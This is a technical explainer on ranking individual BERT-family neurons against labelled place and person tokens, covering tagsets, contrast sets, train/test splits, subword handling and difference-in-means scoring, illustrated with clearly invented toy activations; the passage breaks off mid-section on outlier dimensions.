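# Finding neurons for places, persons and other semantic categories in BERT-family models with labelled tokens

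## What a concept neuron is and what the search starts from

BERT is a language model, a neural network that turns text into numbers that other programs can use to sort, search or label it. It represents each word by a long list of numbers, and researchers call each position in the list a neuron. Some neurons take noticeably higher or lower values on words of one kind, such as place names, than on other words. A neuron that does this for place names is a concept neuron for places. To look for one, a researcher needs text with every word labelled by category, a trained model to run the text through, and a way to score how closely each neuron's values correspond to the labels.

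*Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021), a survey of this research, loosely defines a concept as a group of words that share some linguistic property, which covers anything from words ending in "ed" to the names of cities. A concept neuron is a neuron whose values separate the words in the group from the words outside it. The same neuron may also separate other groups, and the model may not use the difference at all.

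### How BERT turns a sentence into vectors

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT mainly to fill gaps. They picked 15 per cent of the tokens in a text, hid most of them, and adjusted the network to predict the originals from the words on both sides. The training text, English Wikipedia and a large collection of books, had no labels for places or persons. If a neuron responds differently to the two, that is presumably because the distinction helps predict missing words.

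BERT splits text into tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 pieces, and a word that isn't in the vocabulary becomes several tokens. For example, "flightless" becomes "flight" and "##less", where the hash signs show that the piece continues a word. An unusual surname or village name can split in the same way. BERT also adds a special token at the start of the text and another at the end. Each token then receives a vector of 768 numbers, which is the sum of three learned vectors, one each for the piece itself, its position in the sequence, and which of two text segments it belongs to.

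These vectors pass through twelve layers. Each layer takes in one vector per token and puts out one vector per token, again with 768 numbers. Inside the layer, an attention step mixes information from the other tokens into each token's vector, and then a feed-forward block reworks each vector separately. The mixing is what matters for places and persons. "Washington" starts with the same piece vector whether the sentence is about the city or the president, but after a few layers the surrounding words have changed it, and the two occurrences can end up with quite different numbers. (Devlin and colleagues also built a larger BERT, with 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers. The figures of 12 and 768 belong to BERT-base.)

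RoBERTa and its multilingual relative XLM-R have the same architecture as BERT. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) trained the model on 160 gigabytes of text instead of BERT's 16, used a vocabulary of 50,000 pieces built from bytes, and dropped BERT's second training task, which was to judge whether one passage follows another. In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) ran the same neuron searches on all three models in their base sizes, each with 12 layers of 768 neurons.

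A search written for BERT therefore runs on the other two with little change, but its results don't transfer so easily. Training doesn't tie neuron 300 of one model to neuron 300 of another, so someone who finds a good person neuron in BERT has to search again in RoBERTa. Sajjad and colleagues report a comparison by Wu and colleagues (2020) in which different architectures had similar representations overall, but their individual neurons behaved differently.

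### Two different things called a neuron

In the literature, "neuron" refers to two different parts of the network, so numbers reported for one are not comparable with numbers for the other.

Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, use "neuron" to mean one dimension of a representation, even when the representation is the output of a whole transformer layer. Each layer of BERT-base therefore has 768 neurons. Durrani and colleagues count 9,984 in the model, with 768 for each of the twelve layers and another 768 for the input vectors below them. Fan and colleagues also count this way, layer by layer.

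Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, mean a hidden unit inside the feed-forward block. Leaving out constant terms, the block computes

h = act(x W₁) W₂

where x is a token's vector after the attention step. In BERT-base the matrix W₁ turns its 768 numbers into 3,072, the function act bends each of these (large positive values pass almost unchanged, and strongly negative ones shrink to nearly zero), and W₂ brings them back down to 768. Each of the 3,072 numbers in the middle is a neuron in this sense, and Feldhus and Kopf say that it has fired when its value after the bend is positive. Twelve layers give 36,864 of them.

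The two kinds of unit are only loosely connected. An active hidden unit adds a fixed pattern, its row of W₂, to all 768 output dimensions at once. The layer then adds back the vector that entered the block and rescales the result, so each output dimension combines contributions from thousands of hidden units and from every layer below. An output dimension also has no natural "off" value, because a strongly negative value can carry as much information as a strongly positive one. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018) shows this in a translation model of an older type than BERT, where a single neuron takes high positive values on present-tense verbs such as "supports" and high negative values on past forms such as "misappropriated". Checking only for high positive values would miss the neuron's response to past forms.

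Most studies that start from labelled words and rank neurons for them use layer outputs. Studies of where a model stores facts, such as Dai and colleagues (2021), have tended to examine the feed-forward blocks instead. Here, "neuron" alone means one of the 768 output dimensions of a layer, and "feed-forward neuron" means one of the 3,072 hidden units in a feed-forward block.

### Activation, concept and contrast set

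Fan and colleagues write z(n, w) for the activation of neuron n on token w, which is the neuron's numerical value there. Each w is one occurrence in one sentence, so if "Paris" appears forty times in the text, each neuron has forty activations for it, and they generally differ.

A concept C is a set of labelled tokens. Fan and colleagues define its contrast set as D \ C, which is every token in the text D that is not in C. Their example is a concept called "country" whose members are Rome, Paris, London and New York. These are cities, but the wrong name doesn't affect the calculation, which depends only on the set's members. If the labels put "Georgia" among the persons, the search looks for neurons that fit a class of persons that includes Georgia.

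Sajjad and colleagues give the example sentence "Obama receives Netanyahu in the capital of USA", in which semantic tags label Obama and Netanyahu as PER (person) and USA as GEO (geographical name). The table shows these tags with invented activations for two imaginary neurons, A and B, to illustrate the data a search starts from.

| Word | Tag | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama | PER | 2.1 | 1.8 |
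| receives | ENS | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Netanyahu | PER | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| in | REL | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| the | DEF | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| capital | REL | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| of | REL | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| USA | GEO | 0.2 | 1.9 |

For the concept PER, the set C holds two tokens and the contrast set holds six. Neuron A is high on the persons and close to zero everywhere else. Neuron B is high on all three names, so it tracks something more like "this is a name" than "this is a person". B still looks like a good person neuron because it averages 1.9 on the persons and about 0.3 on the contrast set, where five of the six tokens aren't names. More data doesn't solve this problem, because the great majority of tokens in ordinary text aren't names either. Telling A from B requires comparing persons with places directly.

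A scoring method uses activations like these to give each neuron n a score, R(n, C), that measures how strongly the neuron is associated with concept C. Sorting the neurons by this score gives the neuron ranking for the concept. Some methods compute R by comparing a neuron's activations on tokens inside and outside the concept, and others train a classifier and use its weights.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

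The question "Which neurons respond to places?" starts from a concept, and its answer is a list of neurons. It is the question that can be answered most directly with labelled tokens. The list ranks every neuron in the layer, including hundreds that have nothing to do with places.

Researchers can also start from a neuron and look for what it responds to. The usual approach is to collect the words or passages on which the neuron is most active and see what they have in common. This can reveal words that don't fit the neuron's apparent concept. Dalvi and colleagues found a neuron in an English–French translation model that they describe as focused on the names of months, but the ten words that activate it most include "presidential" as well as nine months. A search that starts from the label "month" would find this neuron but miss "presidential". But collecting top words or passages can only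 find those that appear in the text examined. Sajjad and colleagues describe how researchers identified a "horse racing" neuron from its top passages, and how Poerner and colleagues (2018) generated new text to excite it and showed that it responded to racing in general.

Since 2023 much of the field has moved to this second question, using another language model to interpret the neurons. Feldhus and Kopf describe the work that set the pattern, in which Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 describe every feed-forward neuron in GPT-2 XL from the text that activated it, then tested whether a model could predict the neuron's activations from the description alone. Only about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons scored 0.8 or better, on a scale with a maximum of 1. The scores depend on the describing model as well as the neurons, but they give little reason to hope that a typical neuron has a short, accurate name.

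Showing that the model uses a neuron requires a different kind of evidence. A neuron could separate places from everything else perfectly and still have no effect on the model's predictions, because later layers get the same information from somewhere else or don't need it. The standard test is to set the neuron to zero, or to some other fixed value, and measure how the output changes. Sajjad and colleagues state that ranking neurons against labels does not by itself show how much they matter to the model's performance.

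### One neuron or a group

Sajjad and colleagues call a neuron focused if it learns a single concept on its own, and use the term group neurons for those that represent a concept only in combination. Suppose one neuron activates strongly on all names and another on all words that refer to people, including "minister" and "aunt". Neither detects person names well on its own, but their sum might do so very well, since only person names activate both neurons strongly.

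A method that scores each neuron separately will therefore give both neurons middling scores and miss the pair. Checking every combination is impractical, because a single layer of 768 neurons has 294,528 pairs and more than 10²² groups of ten. Training a classifier on all the neurons at once partly solves the problem, since it can give weight to several neurons together, but Sajjad and colleagues note that nobody had yet shown empirically how well this finds groups.

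How many neurons a concept is spread over seems to depend on the concept. In the translation models that Dalvi and colleagues studied, the tag for months of the year needed only a couple of neurons, while the tag for locations was spread over many. They counted the top neurons that together held a quarter of a classifier's total weight for the tag, so the exact numbers depend on that cut-off. The difference makes sense, because there are only twelve months, while the set of place names is open-ended. Names of persons are open-ended too, so one would expect them to be spread over many neurons as well, but this is an analogy from an older kind of network than BERT.

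### From reading units by hand to ranking them by label

Researchers found the first neurons they described in language models by inspecting activations by eye. The models of the time were mostly recurrent networks, which process a text step by step and update one vector as they go. A researcher could print a passage, colour each word by one unit's activation, and look for a pattern. Sajjad and colleagues collect some of the findings. Karpathy and colleagues (2015) found units that stayed active inside quotation marks or brackets. Kádár and colleagues (2017) read the twenty contexts, each five words long, with the largest activations for each unit. In a model trained on image captions, they found one group of words about electronics (camera, laptop, cables) and another about salad. This method works well for a unit with an obvious pattern, but it relies on one person's judgement, can't cover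 a whole network, and doesn't show how many other units do the same job.

Dalvi and colleagues reversed the procedure, starting from the category. They took sentences in which every word had a tag, ran them through recurrent translation and language models, and recorded the activations for each word. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the tag from the activations, and ranked the neurons by the size of their weights in the classifier. For semantic tags, including location, they had 42,000 labelled English sentences for training. They called this method Linguistic Correlation Analysis. Durrani and colleagues applied it to BERT and three other pretrained models in 2020, and by 2023 Fan and colleagues had compared six ranking methods on BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R.

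### The steps of the search

1. Choose a text and a set of labels, so that every word has a tag such as PER or GEO.
2. Run the text through the trained model without changing the model, and save the 768 activations of every token at every layer. Where the model has split a word into pieces, settle on one vector for the word. The eight words of the Obama sentence alone give 8 × 12 × 768 = 73,728 numbers.
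3. Pick one concept. Put its tokens in C and decide which of the remaining tokens will serve as the contrast.
4. Compute R(n, C) for every neuron, either one layer at a time, as Fan and colleagues do, or across all the layers together.
5. Sort the neurons by score and keep the top of the list. Fan and colleagues keep 10, 30 or 50 per layer.
6. Check the ranking on labelled words that played no part in making it, and against a random choice of neurons.
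7. Change the top neurons while the model is running, and measure whether its predictions change with them.

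## Preparing the labelled tokens and their activations

A neuron's score depends on which tokens count as places and which tokens the researcher compares them with, so the researcher chooses both sets before computing scores. The labels can come from people who tagged text by hand, from clusters of BERT's vectors that people then named, or from another language model.

### Tags that already exist

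The Parallel Meaning Bank is a collection of translated texts in English, German, Italian and Dutch with a semantic tag on every word. *Towards Universal Semantic Tagging* (2017) sets out the tags. Persons are tagged PER and organisations ORG. Places have two tags. GPE (geo-political entity) covers regions that political or social groups define, such as countries, and GEO covers all other geographical names, such as rivers. Words like "minister", which refer to people without naming them, are tagged ROL, for role.

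The two place tags, GPE and GEO, are easy to mix up. Under the 2017 definition, the USA is a GPE, but Sajjad and colleagues tag it as GEO in their example sentence about Obama and Netanyahu. Depending on which version of the tags they downloaded, someone searching for GEO neurons might be looking for places in general, or for rivers and mountains but not countries. Listing the most common words under each tag quickly shows which meaning applies.

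The Parallel Meaning Bank's January 2024 release of the tags has 14,129 English entries, up from 5,438 in the 2018 version. The other three languages have between 1,354 and 2,924 each. The release includes "silver" data, which a program tagged and people have not fully corrected. Fan and colleagues tested only the tags IST (a class of modifiers), NOW (present tense) and EXS (events without tense), which have little to do with names, so their comparison of ranking methods applies to places and persons only by analogy.

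Named-entity corpora label only names. CoNLL-2003 marks news text with four types: person, location, organisation and miscellaneous. OntoNotes has eighteen types. Both it and the Parallel Meaning Bank divide places into GPE (countries and cities), LOC (features such as mountain ranges) and FAC (buildings and airports). *Universal NER* (2023), a multilingual benchmark, uses three broad types. Its PER covers names of real or fictional people but not common nouns, and its LOC covers all named locations.

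Named-entity corpora usually mark where a name begins. *Building a Massive Corpus for Named Entity Recognition* (2019) gives the example "John Smith went to Rio de Janeiro", where "Rio" has the tag B-LOC (beginning of a location) and "de" and "Janeiro" have I-LOC (inside one). Fan and colleagues treat every tag as its own concept, including B- and I- tags for phrase types. Doing this with location tags would put "Janeiro" in the contrast set for B-LOC. Anyone looking for place neurons should first merge the two tags and decide whether "de" belongs among the places.

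Corpora also differ on how to label a country's name when it stands for something other than its territory. The guidelines in *Cross-lingual Named Entity Corpus for Slavic Languages* (2024) label "Poland" as LOC whether it means the land, the government or the national team, and switch to ORG only for unrelated uses, such as a band called "Russia". *Building a Massive Corpus for Named Entity Recognition* describes labels made by matching text against lists of names, so a country's name is always labelled as a location. If a neuron has a high activation on "Poland" in "flights to Poland" and a low one in "Poland won on penalties", the low value counts as a miss under either rule, though the neuron may track places more strictly than the labels do. List-matched labels also make it possible for a neuron that reflects only the spelling of the word to score perfectly.

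### Concepts made from BERT's own vectors

With existing tags, we can only find neurons for categories that somebody chose in advance. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) instead grouped tokens with similar BERT-base vectors and asked people to name the groups, producing BERT ConceptNet (BCN).

The researchers drew 250,000 sentences, about 5 million tokens, from a collection of 2018 news. Clustering vectors for all these tokens would have taken too much memory, since even 200,000 vectors need about 400 gigabytes. They therefore dropped words that occurred only once or more than ten times, along with grammatical words such as "the", which left about 210,000 tokens. If applied as described, the upper limit would also remove common names such as London.

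They then clustered each layer's vectors with Ward's method. It begins with every vector in a cluster of its own and keeps merging two clusters at a time, always choosing the pair that adds least to the spread within clusters. For clusters A and B the added spread is

Δ(A, B) = (|A| |B| / (|A| + |B|)) ‖m_A − m_B‖²

where |A| is the number of vectors in A and m_A is their average. The merging stopped at 1,000 clusters, a number that Dalvi and colleagues chose by trial to avoid both very large clusters and clusters with fewer than five different words.

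The human annotation covered only 279 clusters, picked at random from the last layer. Three annotators saw each cluster as a word cloud, along with the sentences its words came from. They judged whether the cluster was meaningful and, if so, named it. After disagreements were resolved, 243 clusters (87 per cent) counted as meaningful.

Agreement on this question was 0.61 by Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

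κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The observed agreement was 0.917, but nearly all the answers were yes, so annotators would have agreed about 79 per cent of the time by chance. Correcting for this gives 0.61, which Dalvi and colleagues call substantial. The figure measures each annotator's agreement with the final, consolidated answer, which presumably drew on that annotator's answer, so agreement between the annotators may have been lower. It also covers only whether a cluster means something, and they report no agreement figure for the names.

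The annotators produced 174 labels, of which 152 are semantic, and one cluster can have several. To get more tokens for each label, Dalvi and colleagues trained a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) to assign new tokens to the named clusters. On held-out data, 75 per cent of its assignments were correct. They ran it on 2 million more news sentences and kept only the tokens it assigned with more than 97 per cent confidence, which gave 997,195 labelled tokens. The table lists some of the labels for places and persons, with counts from this larger set.

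| BCN label, shortened | Tokens | Word types | Tokens per type |
|---|---|---|---|
| City or county, California | 19,267 | 297 | 65 |
| City, upper case, first word of sentence | 3,279 | 289 | 11 |
| Location, Canada | 2,597 | 236 | 11 |
| Location, Germany | 1,951 | 85 | 23 |
| County ending in "-shire" | 407 | 15 | 27 |
| Last name | 5,911 | 1,164 | 5 |
| Last name, Indian subcontinent | 3,515 | 1,491 | 2 |
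| Person, first word of sentence | 3,481 | 1,772 | 2 |
| Muslim name | 2,748 | 106 | 26 |
| First name | 518 | 195 | 3 |

A word type is a distinct spelling, so forty occurrences of "Paris" are forty tokens of one type. BCN is attractive because its labels are much narrower than PER or GPE, but this also makes them awkward to combine. Thirteen entries in the full list include the word "location". Together they contain 37,779 tokens, just over half of which are in the Californian entry. If these entries are merged into one "place" concept, the neurons a search finds for it could largely be neurons for California.

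The Qatar Computing Research Institute's project page, *BERT Concept Net*, gives larger totals than the paper: 219 concepts and 1.7 million tokens. The page doesn't explain the difference, but it describes BCN as a growing dataset, so later additions probably account for it. The paper is also slightly inconsistent with itself, since its appendix mentions 183 labels. A study that uses BCN should record the version.

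### Why BCN labels are partly circular

BCN's concepts are groups of tokens that sit close together in BERT's last layer. If last-layer neurons separate "German places" from other tokens, that is partly because Ward's method would not have clustered those tokens if they were not separable.

The expansion to a million tokens adds to the problem because it kept a token only if a linear classifier applied to BERT's vectors was almost certain of its label. The added tokens therefore include few borderline cases, where a neuron search might fail. Several ranking methods also train a linear classifier on the same vectors, and this classifier needs to do little more than reproduce the one that assigned the labels. Testing it on held-out tokens doesn't avoid this, because they were labelled in the same way.

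The circularity doesn't guarantee that any single neuron separates a concept, because Ward's method uses distances over all 768 neurons, and a cluster can differ from the others by small amounts on hundreds of them. However, a squared distance adds up the squared differences on each neuron, so neurons with a wide range of values influence the clusters most. For that reason alone, they are likely to appear near the top of a ranking based on raw activations.

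BCN is still useful for suggesting concepts that no standard tagset has. A finding based on it would be more convincing if it also held for new text that people had labelled without looking at BERT's vectors. For German places, that could be a few hundred news sentences in which a reader has marked the German towns. Searching in RoBERTa with labels from BERT's clusters also reduces the circularity but doesn't remove it, since models with similar training probably group many words in similar ways.

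### Labels from a language model

Naming clusters by hand is slow, so people named only 279, all from one layer of one model. QCRI's *Transformers Concept Net* uses ChatGPT to name clusters instead. It contains 600 clusters per layer for BERT, RoBERTa, XLM-RoBERTa, XLNet and ALBERT. Its total of 39,000 concepts is consistent with 13 layers per model (the input vectors and the twelve layers above them). One cluster from BERT's twelfth layer is named "Geographic Locations in California", and one from ALBERT's ninth is named "Political Figures".

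Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023), who made the dataset, describe ChatGPT's names for the clusters as highly accurate. But an accurate name can still be too broad. A broad name could be harmless in a browsing tool but spoil a neuron search, for example if ChatGPT named a cluster of cities "locations" and the researcher pooled it with clusters of rivers.

Each name also applies to a whole cluster, so if ten tokens in a cluster of Californian places are surnames, they are mislabelled as places, and an evaluation of cluster names doesn't count them as errors. The downloads include the source sentences, so a researcher can read a sample of tokens and estimate how common this is. The circularity is the same as in BCN, but this dataset improves on BCN by having clusters for every layer, so a researcher can take a concept from one layer or model and search for its neurons in another.

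For broad categories like place and person, hand-labelled text is the safer starting point, and the cluster-based sets are most useful for narrower concepts.

### What to compare the places with

Researchers usually contrast the place tokens with a random sample of all other tokens, as Fan and colleagues do, and as Dalvi and colleagues did when they looked for neurons that respond to Muslim names. Random tokens differ from place names in many ways unrelated to places. In the newspaper text that Fan and colleagues used for parts of speech, only 4,902 of 40,137 labelled tokens, about one in eight, are proper nouns. With a contrast set like that, a neuron that responds to all names, such as neuron B in the invented table in the previous section, gets a high score.

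Some evidence suggests that BERT's vectors strongly reflect these irrelevant properties. Dalvi and colleagues counted how many of the 1,000 last-layer clusters matched a known category, with a match requiring at least 90 per cent of a cluster's tokens to belong to the category. Patterns of capital letters matched 229 clusters, while semantic tags matched only 96. Another 35 consisted of words that opened a sentence. The comparison favours capitals because there are few ways to capitalise a word but dozens of semantic tags, which makes the 90 per cent threshold easier to reach for capitals. Still, a neuron that appears to respond to places could well be responding to one of these properties.

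| What the neuron may respond to | Why it looks like a place neuron | Comparison that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Capital letters | Place names have them and most words don't | Places against capitalised words that aren't names, such as "Yesterday" at the start of a sentence or ordinary words in headlines |
| Being a proper noun | Every place name is one | Places against names of persons and organisations |
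| Opening a sentence | News reports often begin with a city | Places that open sentences against other words that open sentences |
| A few frequent names | They supply most of the place tokens | Place names the ranking never used, against equally new names of persons |

BCN's own labels show how these properties get tangled. One entry in the earlier table covers cities in upper case at the start of a sentence, probably because news agencies open reports with a line such as "BERLIN". A neuron that separates these 3,279 tokens from random words could be responding to the city, the capitals, the position, or any mixture of the three. (A numerical example of a capital-letter neuron comes with the scoring methods.)

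National origin can also mislead. BCN has both German places and German surnames, and a neuron might respond to anything German. Comparing German places with German surnames keeps the origin constant. For persons, the ROL tag helps distinguish neurons that track people from those that track names. "Minister" refers to a person but isn't a name, so a neuron that is high on "Obama" and "minister" but low on "Paris" tracks people, while one that is high on "Obama" and "Paris" tracks names.

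The strictest comparison uses the same word in both categories, such as "Washington" the city and "Washington" the president, so that spelling and capitals are identical and only the context differs. Such pairs are too rare to base a whole ranking on, but they make a good final test. Labels made by matching words against a list can't provide these pairs, because they give every occurrence of a word the same label.

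If a researcher compares places only with persons and leaves out the random sample, a person neuron looks just as good as a place neuron. Neuron A in the invented table is high only on the two persons, so it separates places from persons perfectly without responding to places at all. A researcher can catch this by checking each neuron's average activation on places, persons and ordinary words. A place neuron's average on places should differ clearly from the other two.

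With BCN, the contrast set needs more care, because a token without a label may still belong to the concept. In sample sentences on QCRI's page, "Arsene Wenger" and the basketball player "Hickson" have no label. The labels cover only the clusters that people named, and only the tokens that passed the 97 per cent threshold. At about twenty tokens a sentence, the 2 million sentences contain roughly 40 million tokens, and BCN labels about one in forty. A contrast set drawn from the rest will include many persons and places, which lowers the scores of neurons that respond to them. Drawing the contrast set from tokens with a different BCN label avoids most of this problem.

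### How many tokens, and in what proportion

Fan and colleagues use as many contrast tokens as concept tokens, as do Dalvi and colleagues. If only 2 per cent of tokens were places, a classifier could label every token "not a place" and be right 98 per cent of the time without using any neuron. With equal numbers, guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, and any accuracy above that has to come from the activations.

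A set with equal numbers of places and other tokens makes a neuron look more specific than it would be in running text. Suppose a neuron, with a suitable cut-off, picks out 90 per cent of places and 10 per cent of other tokens. In a balanced set, 90 per cent of its picks are places. In text where places make up 2 per cent of tokens, it picks 1.8 places and 9.8 other tokens out of every hundred, so about 16 per cent of its picks are places. It makes sense to rank neurons on balanced data, then also report how the top ones behave on ordinary text.

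Fan and colleagues dropped every concept with fewer than 200 examples to keep classifier training stable. Test accuracy is still quite noisy for a concept with 200 examples. Their split of 70 per cent for training, 15 for tuning and 15 for testing leaves 30 concept tokens and 30 contrast tokens for the test, and an accuracy of 90 per cent measured on 60 tokens has a standard error of about 4 points.

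There is also a risk in ranking so many neurons at once. Suppose that none of the 768 neurons in a layer has anything to do with a concept, and treat them as independent for a rough estimate. The largest difference in average activation between the two groups will then still be about 3.3 standard errors. With 200 tokens on each side, one standard error is a tenth of the neuron's standard deviation:

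√(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.1

So the best neuron would show a difference of about a third of a standard deviation through luck alone.

Tokens of the same word aren't independent examples either. The "-shire" counties have 407 tokens, well above the minimum, but only 15 word types. If every occurrence of a county's name had the same activation, the concept would contain only 15 separate examples, and luck could produce a difference of almost 0.9 standard deviations. Activations vary with context, so the effective number of independent examples is between 15 and 407. Requiring a minimum number of word types as well as tokens would guard against this, and so would limiting the number of occurrences of each name. A limit of ten per type would cut the Californian entry from 19,267 tokens to at most 2,970.

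### Keeping word types apart

The check on a ranking needs labelled tokens that played no part in making it, and a random split of tokens doesn't quite provide them. With 70 per cent of tokens in the training part, a test token whose word occurs k times in the data has another occurrence of the same word in training with probability

1 − 0.3^(k−1)

That is 70 per cent for a word that occurs twice and 99 per cent for one that occurs five times. The Muslim names in BCN occur 26 times each on average, so practically every name in a random test set is also in the training set. A classifier could do well by memorising 106 names. (Control tasks, which give each word a random label, measure how much of this memorising a classifier can do.)

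The remedy is to list the distinct words, assign 70 per cent of them to training and the rest to tuning and testing, and put all occurrences of a word in the same set. The contrast set needs the same treatment, or a classifier can memorise the ordinary words and label anything unfamiliar a place. If a neuron ranking works on towns that were not used to produce it, the neurons respond to something that towns share. Fan and colleagues give only the percentages for their split and do not mention word types, so high accuracies from that kind of set-up may partly reflect memorising.

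Names with several words can share a word across the training and test parts, as "New York" and "New Delhi" share "New", so it is better to assign whole names and then check for shared words. All occurrences of a word that can be both a place and a person, such as "Washington", should also go in the same part. The test part is best, because there they can also be used to compare the word's two senses.

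### From word pieces to one vector per word

The labels belong to words, while BERT produces a vector for each piece of a word. Dalvi and colleagues average the vectors of a word's pieces, but a researcher could also keep only the first or the last. If BERT splits a village name into three pieces, and a neuron has activations of 0.3, 0.5 and 2.2 on them, the neuron's value for the word is 0.3 using the first piece, 2.2 using the last, and 1.0 using the average. This choice could move the neuron from near the top of a ranking to the middle, even with the same model and text.

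The average of several activations tends to be less extreme than a single activation, so names that BERT splits into many pieces tend to have milder activations than names it keeps whole. BERT splits rare surnames and village names most often, so a place neuron may seem to respond weakly to villages only because of the averaging. Comparing names with the same number of pieces shows whether this is happening.

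Sources also differ in what they count as a word. The Parallel Meaning Bank treats a name as a single token even if it contains spaces (Evang and Wurm, 2022, *Die Parallel Meaning Bank*). "Rio de Janeiro" is therefore one example with one averaged vector, while a corpus with B- and I- tags has three examples, one of which is "de". Anyone combining the two sources should first join the B- and I- words into whole names. The activations of the separate pieces are also worth keeping, because a later test that changes a neuron inside the running model changes it on pieces rather than on averages.

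### Which layer to search

Most studies rank the neurons of each layer separately, and there is reason to expect the results to differ between layers. Dalvi and colleagues matched the clusters in every layer of BERT to known categories. Clusters based on shared strings of letters were most common in the input vectors and became less common in later layers. Clusters that matched semantic tags were most common in the middle and higher layers. Capitalisation also became more prominent in higher layers, and clusters of sentence-opening words appeared mainly in the last layers. So capitalisation and sentence position are most likely to be mistaken for place or person in the same layers where those categories are likely to be clearest. These results describe clusters of whole vectors, and individual neurons may follow a different pattern.

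The pattern was broadly the same in RoBERTa, but information about the first word of a sentence increased with each layer until the last few. Controlling for position in the contrast set therefore matters in more of RoBERTa's layers.

The last layer has other drawbacks. Fan and colleagues found it the hardest to interpret and attributed this to strong correlations between its neurons. If two neurons' activations rise and fall together, a method may rank either one at the top and the other much lower. BCN's clusters also come from the last layer, so the circularity of using BCN is worst there.

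A sensible plan is to start with a middle layer, such as the sixth, then repeat the search in every layer. The input vectors are a useful baseline because the surrounding words haven't yet affected them. If neurons there separate places from persons as well as neurons in layer 6 do, the spelling of the words is enough to explain the result. The single best layer, if one is needed, should be chosen using the tuning data, because picking the highest of twelve test scores would make that score too optimistic.

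## Scoring each neuron by its activations

Once the activations are saved, scoring a neuron takes very little arithmetic. For example, a researcher can subtract the neuron's average activation on other words from its average on words labelled as places. Several such scores exist, and they differ in how they treat a neuron's scale (one neuron's activations may vary by tenths and another's by tens) and in whether they use the sizes of the activations or only their order. These choices can change which neuron ranks highest.

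The table gives invented activations for three imaginary neurons on three places, three persons and three lower-case words. (They are not the A and B of the Obama example.)

| Neuron | Places | Persons | Lower-case words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 1.8, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.0 | 0.1, 0.0, −0.1 |
| B | 1.5, 1.4, 1.6 | 1.55, 1.65, 1.3 | 0.0, 0.1, −0.1 |
| C | 9, 3, 6 | 5, 2, 5 | 7, 4, 1 |

A is high on two places and slightly raised on the third. B is close to 1.5 on every name. C varies a lot on all kinds of word and is somewhat higher on places on average. With the three places as the concept and the other six tokens as the contrast set, four scores give four different orders:

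| Score | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 1.35 | 0.75 | 2.0 | C, A, B |
| Difference ÷ standard deviation over all nine tokens | 1.77 | 1.05 | 0.85 | A, B, C |
| Difference ÷ range on the places (MeanSelect) | 0.84 | 3.75 | 0.33 | B, A, C |
| Intersection over union, top three tokens | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | A, C, B |

Nine tokens exaggerate the disagreement, but its causes are the same in a large dataset.

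The contrast set matters as much as the formula. If we compare the places with the persons only, B's difference is 1.5 − 1.5 = 0, so B tracks capital letters rather than places in particular. Rescaling B's 0.75 would not have shown this.

### The difference in means

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, proposed the simplest of these scores. They call it Probeless because it needs no probe, meaning no classifier trained on the activations. In the version that Fan and colleagues print, the score of neuron n for concept C is

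R(n, C) = μ(C) − μ(Ĉ)

where μ(C) is the neuron's average activation on the concept's tokens and μ(Ĉ) its average on the contrast set. The researcher computes this for all 768 neurons in a layer and sorts them. It takes seconds, since the only work is averaging.

The original formula is different in two ways. Antverg and Belinkov studied grammatical attributes such as number and tense in multilingual BERT, where a word that has the attribute takes one of several values (singular or plural, say). They average the neuron's activations for each value and add up the absolute differences between the averages:

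r(n) = Σ |q_z(n) − q_z′(n)|, over all pairs of values z and z′

Taking absolute differences changes what happens to neurons that fall on the concept. Imagine a neuron whose activations are A's with the sign reversed. It separates places from other words exactly as well as A does, but its signed difference is −1.35, which puts it near the bottom of the list. With absolute differences it ties with A. In a layer's output a low value can carry as much information as a high one, so I would expect a signed ranking to miss many good neurons. It is safer to rank by absolute difference and record the sign separately. (Fan and colleagues may have done this in practice. Up to 66 per cent of their top Probeless neurons were also top neurons under Linguistic Correlation Analysis, which uses absolute weights, and such a large overlap would be odd if every falling neuron were missing.)

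The other difference is in the contrast set. Antverg and Belinkov leave out words that lack the attribute, such as words with no gender when ranking neurons for gender. If the attribute is "type of name" with the values place and person, ordinary words are excluded and B correctly scores zero. But this formula gives one ranking for the whole attribute, so with three or more values a neuron can score highly without singling out places. If we treat places, persons and lower-case words as three values, A scores 2.8 and B scores 3.0, because B separates the lower-case words from both types of name and the sum counts this twice. For a list of place neurons, the two-group version with a carefully chosen contrast set is more useful.

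Probeless rankings can be stable across languages. In layer 7 of multilingual BERT, the rankings for number in Spanish and number in French shared 70 of their top 100 neurons, while two random lists would share about 13. Number is a grammatical category, and place names might behave differently. Antverg and Belinkov also found that changing neurons chosen by Probeless altered the model's predictions more than changing neurons chosen by two classifier-based rankings.

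### Why a few large-valued neurons can dominate

The main weakness of the raw difference is that it depends on each neuron's scale. Neuron C has the largest difference in the example, but it activates more strongly on a lower-case word (7) than on two of the three places. It comes first only because all its differences are large.

Some neurons in BERT take very large values that have little to do with what a word means. *BERT Busters* (2021) identifies two such outlier dimensions in the uncased version of BERT-base, 308 and 381. Dimension 308 takes very large values in most layers, and 381 does so in layers 7 to 10. Up to 95 per cent of the tokens in a sample of Wikipedia text had abnormally large values on such dimensions. *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (2020) finds outliers at dimension 557 in BERT-base and at 77 and 588 in RoBERTa-base. The dimensions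 reported for BERT probably differ because the two studies used different versions of BERT-base.

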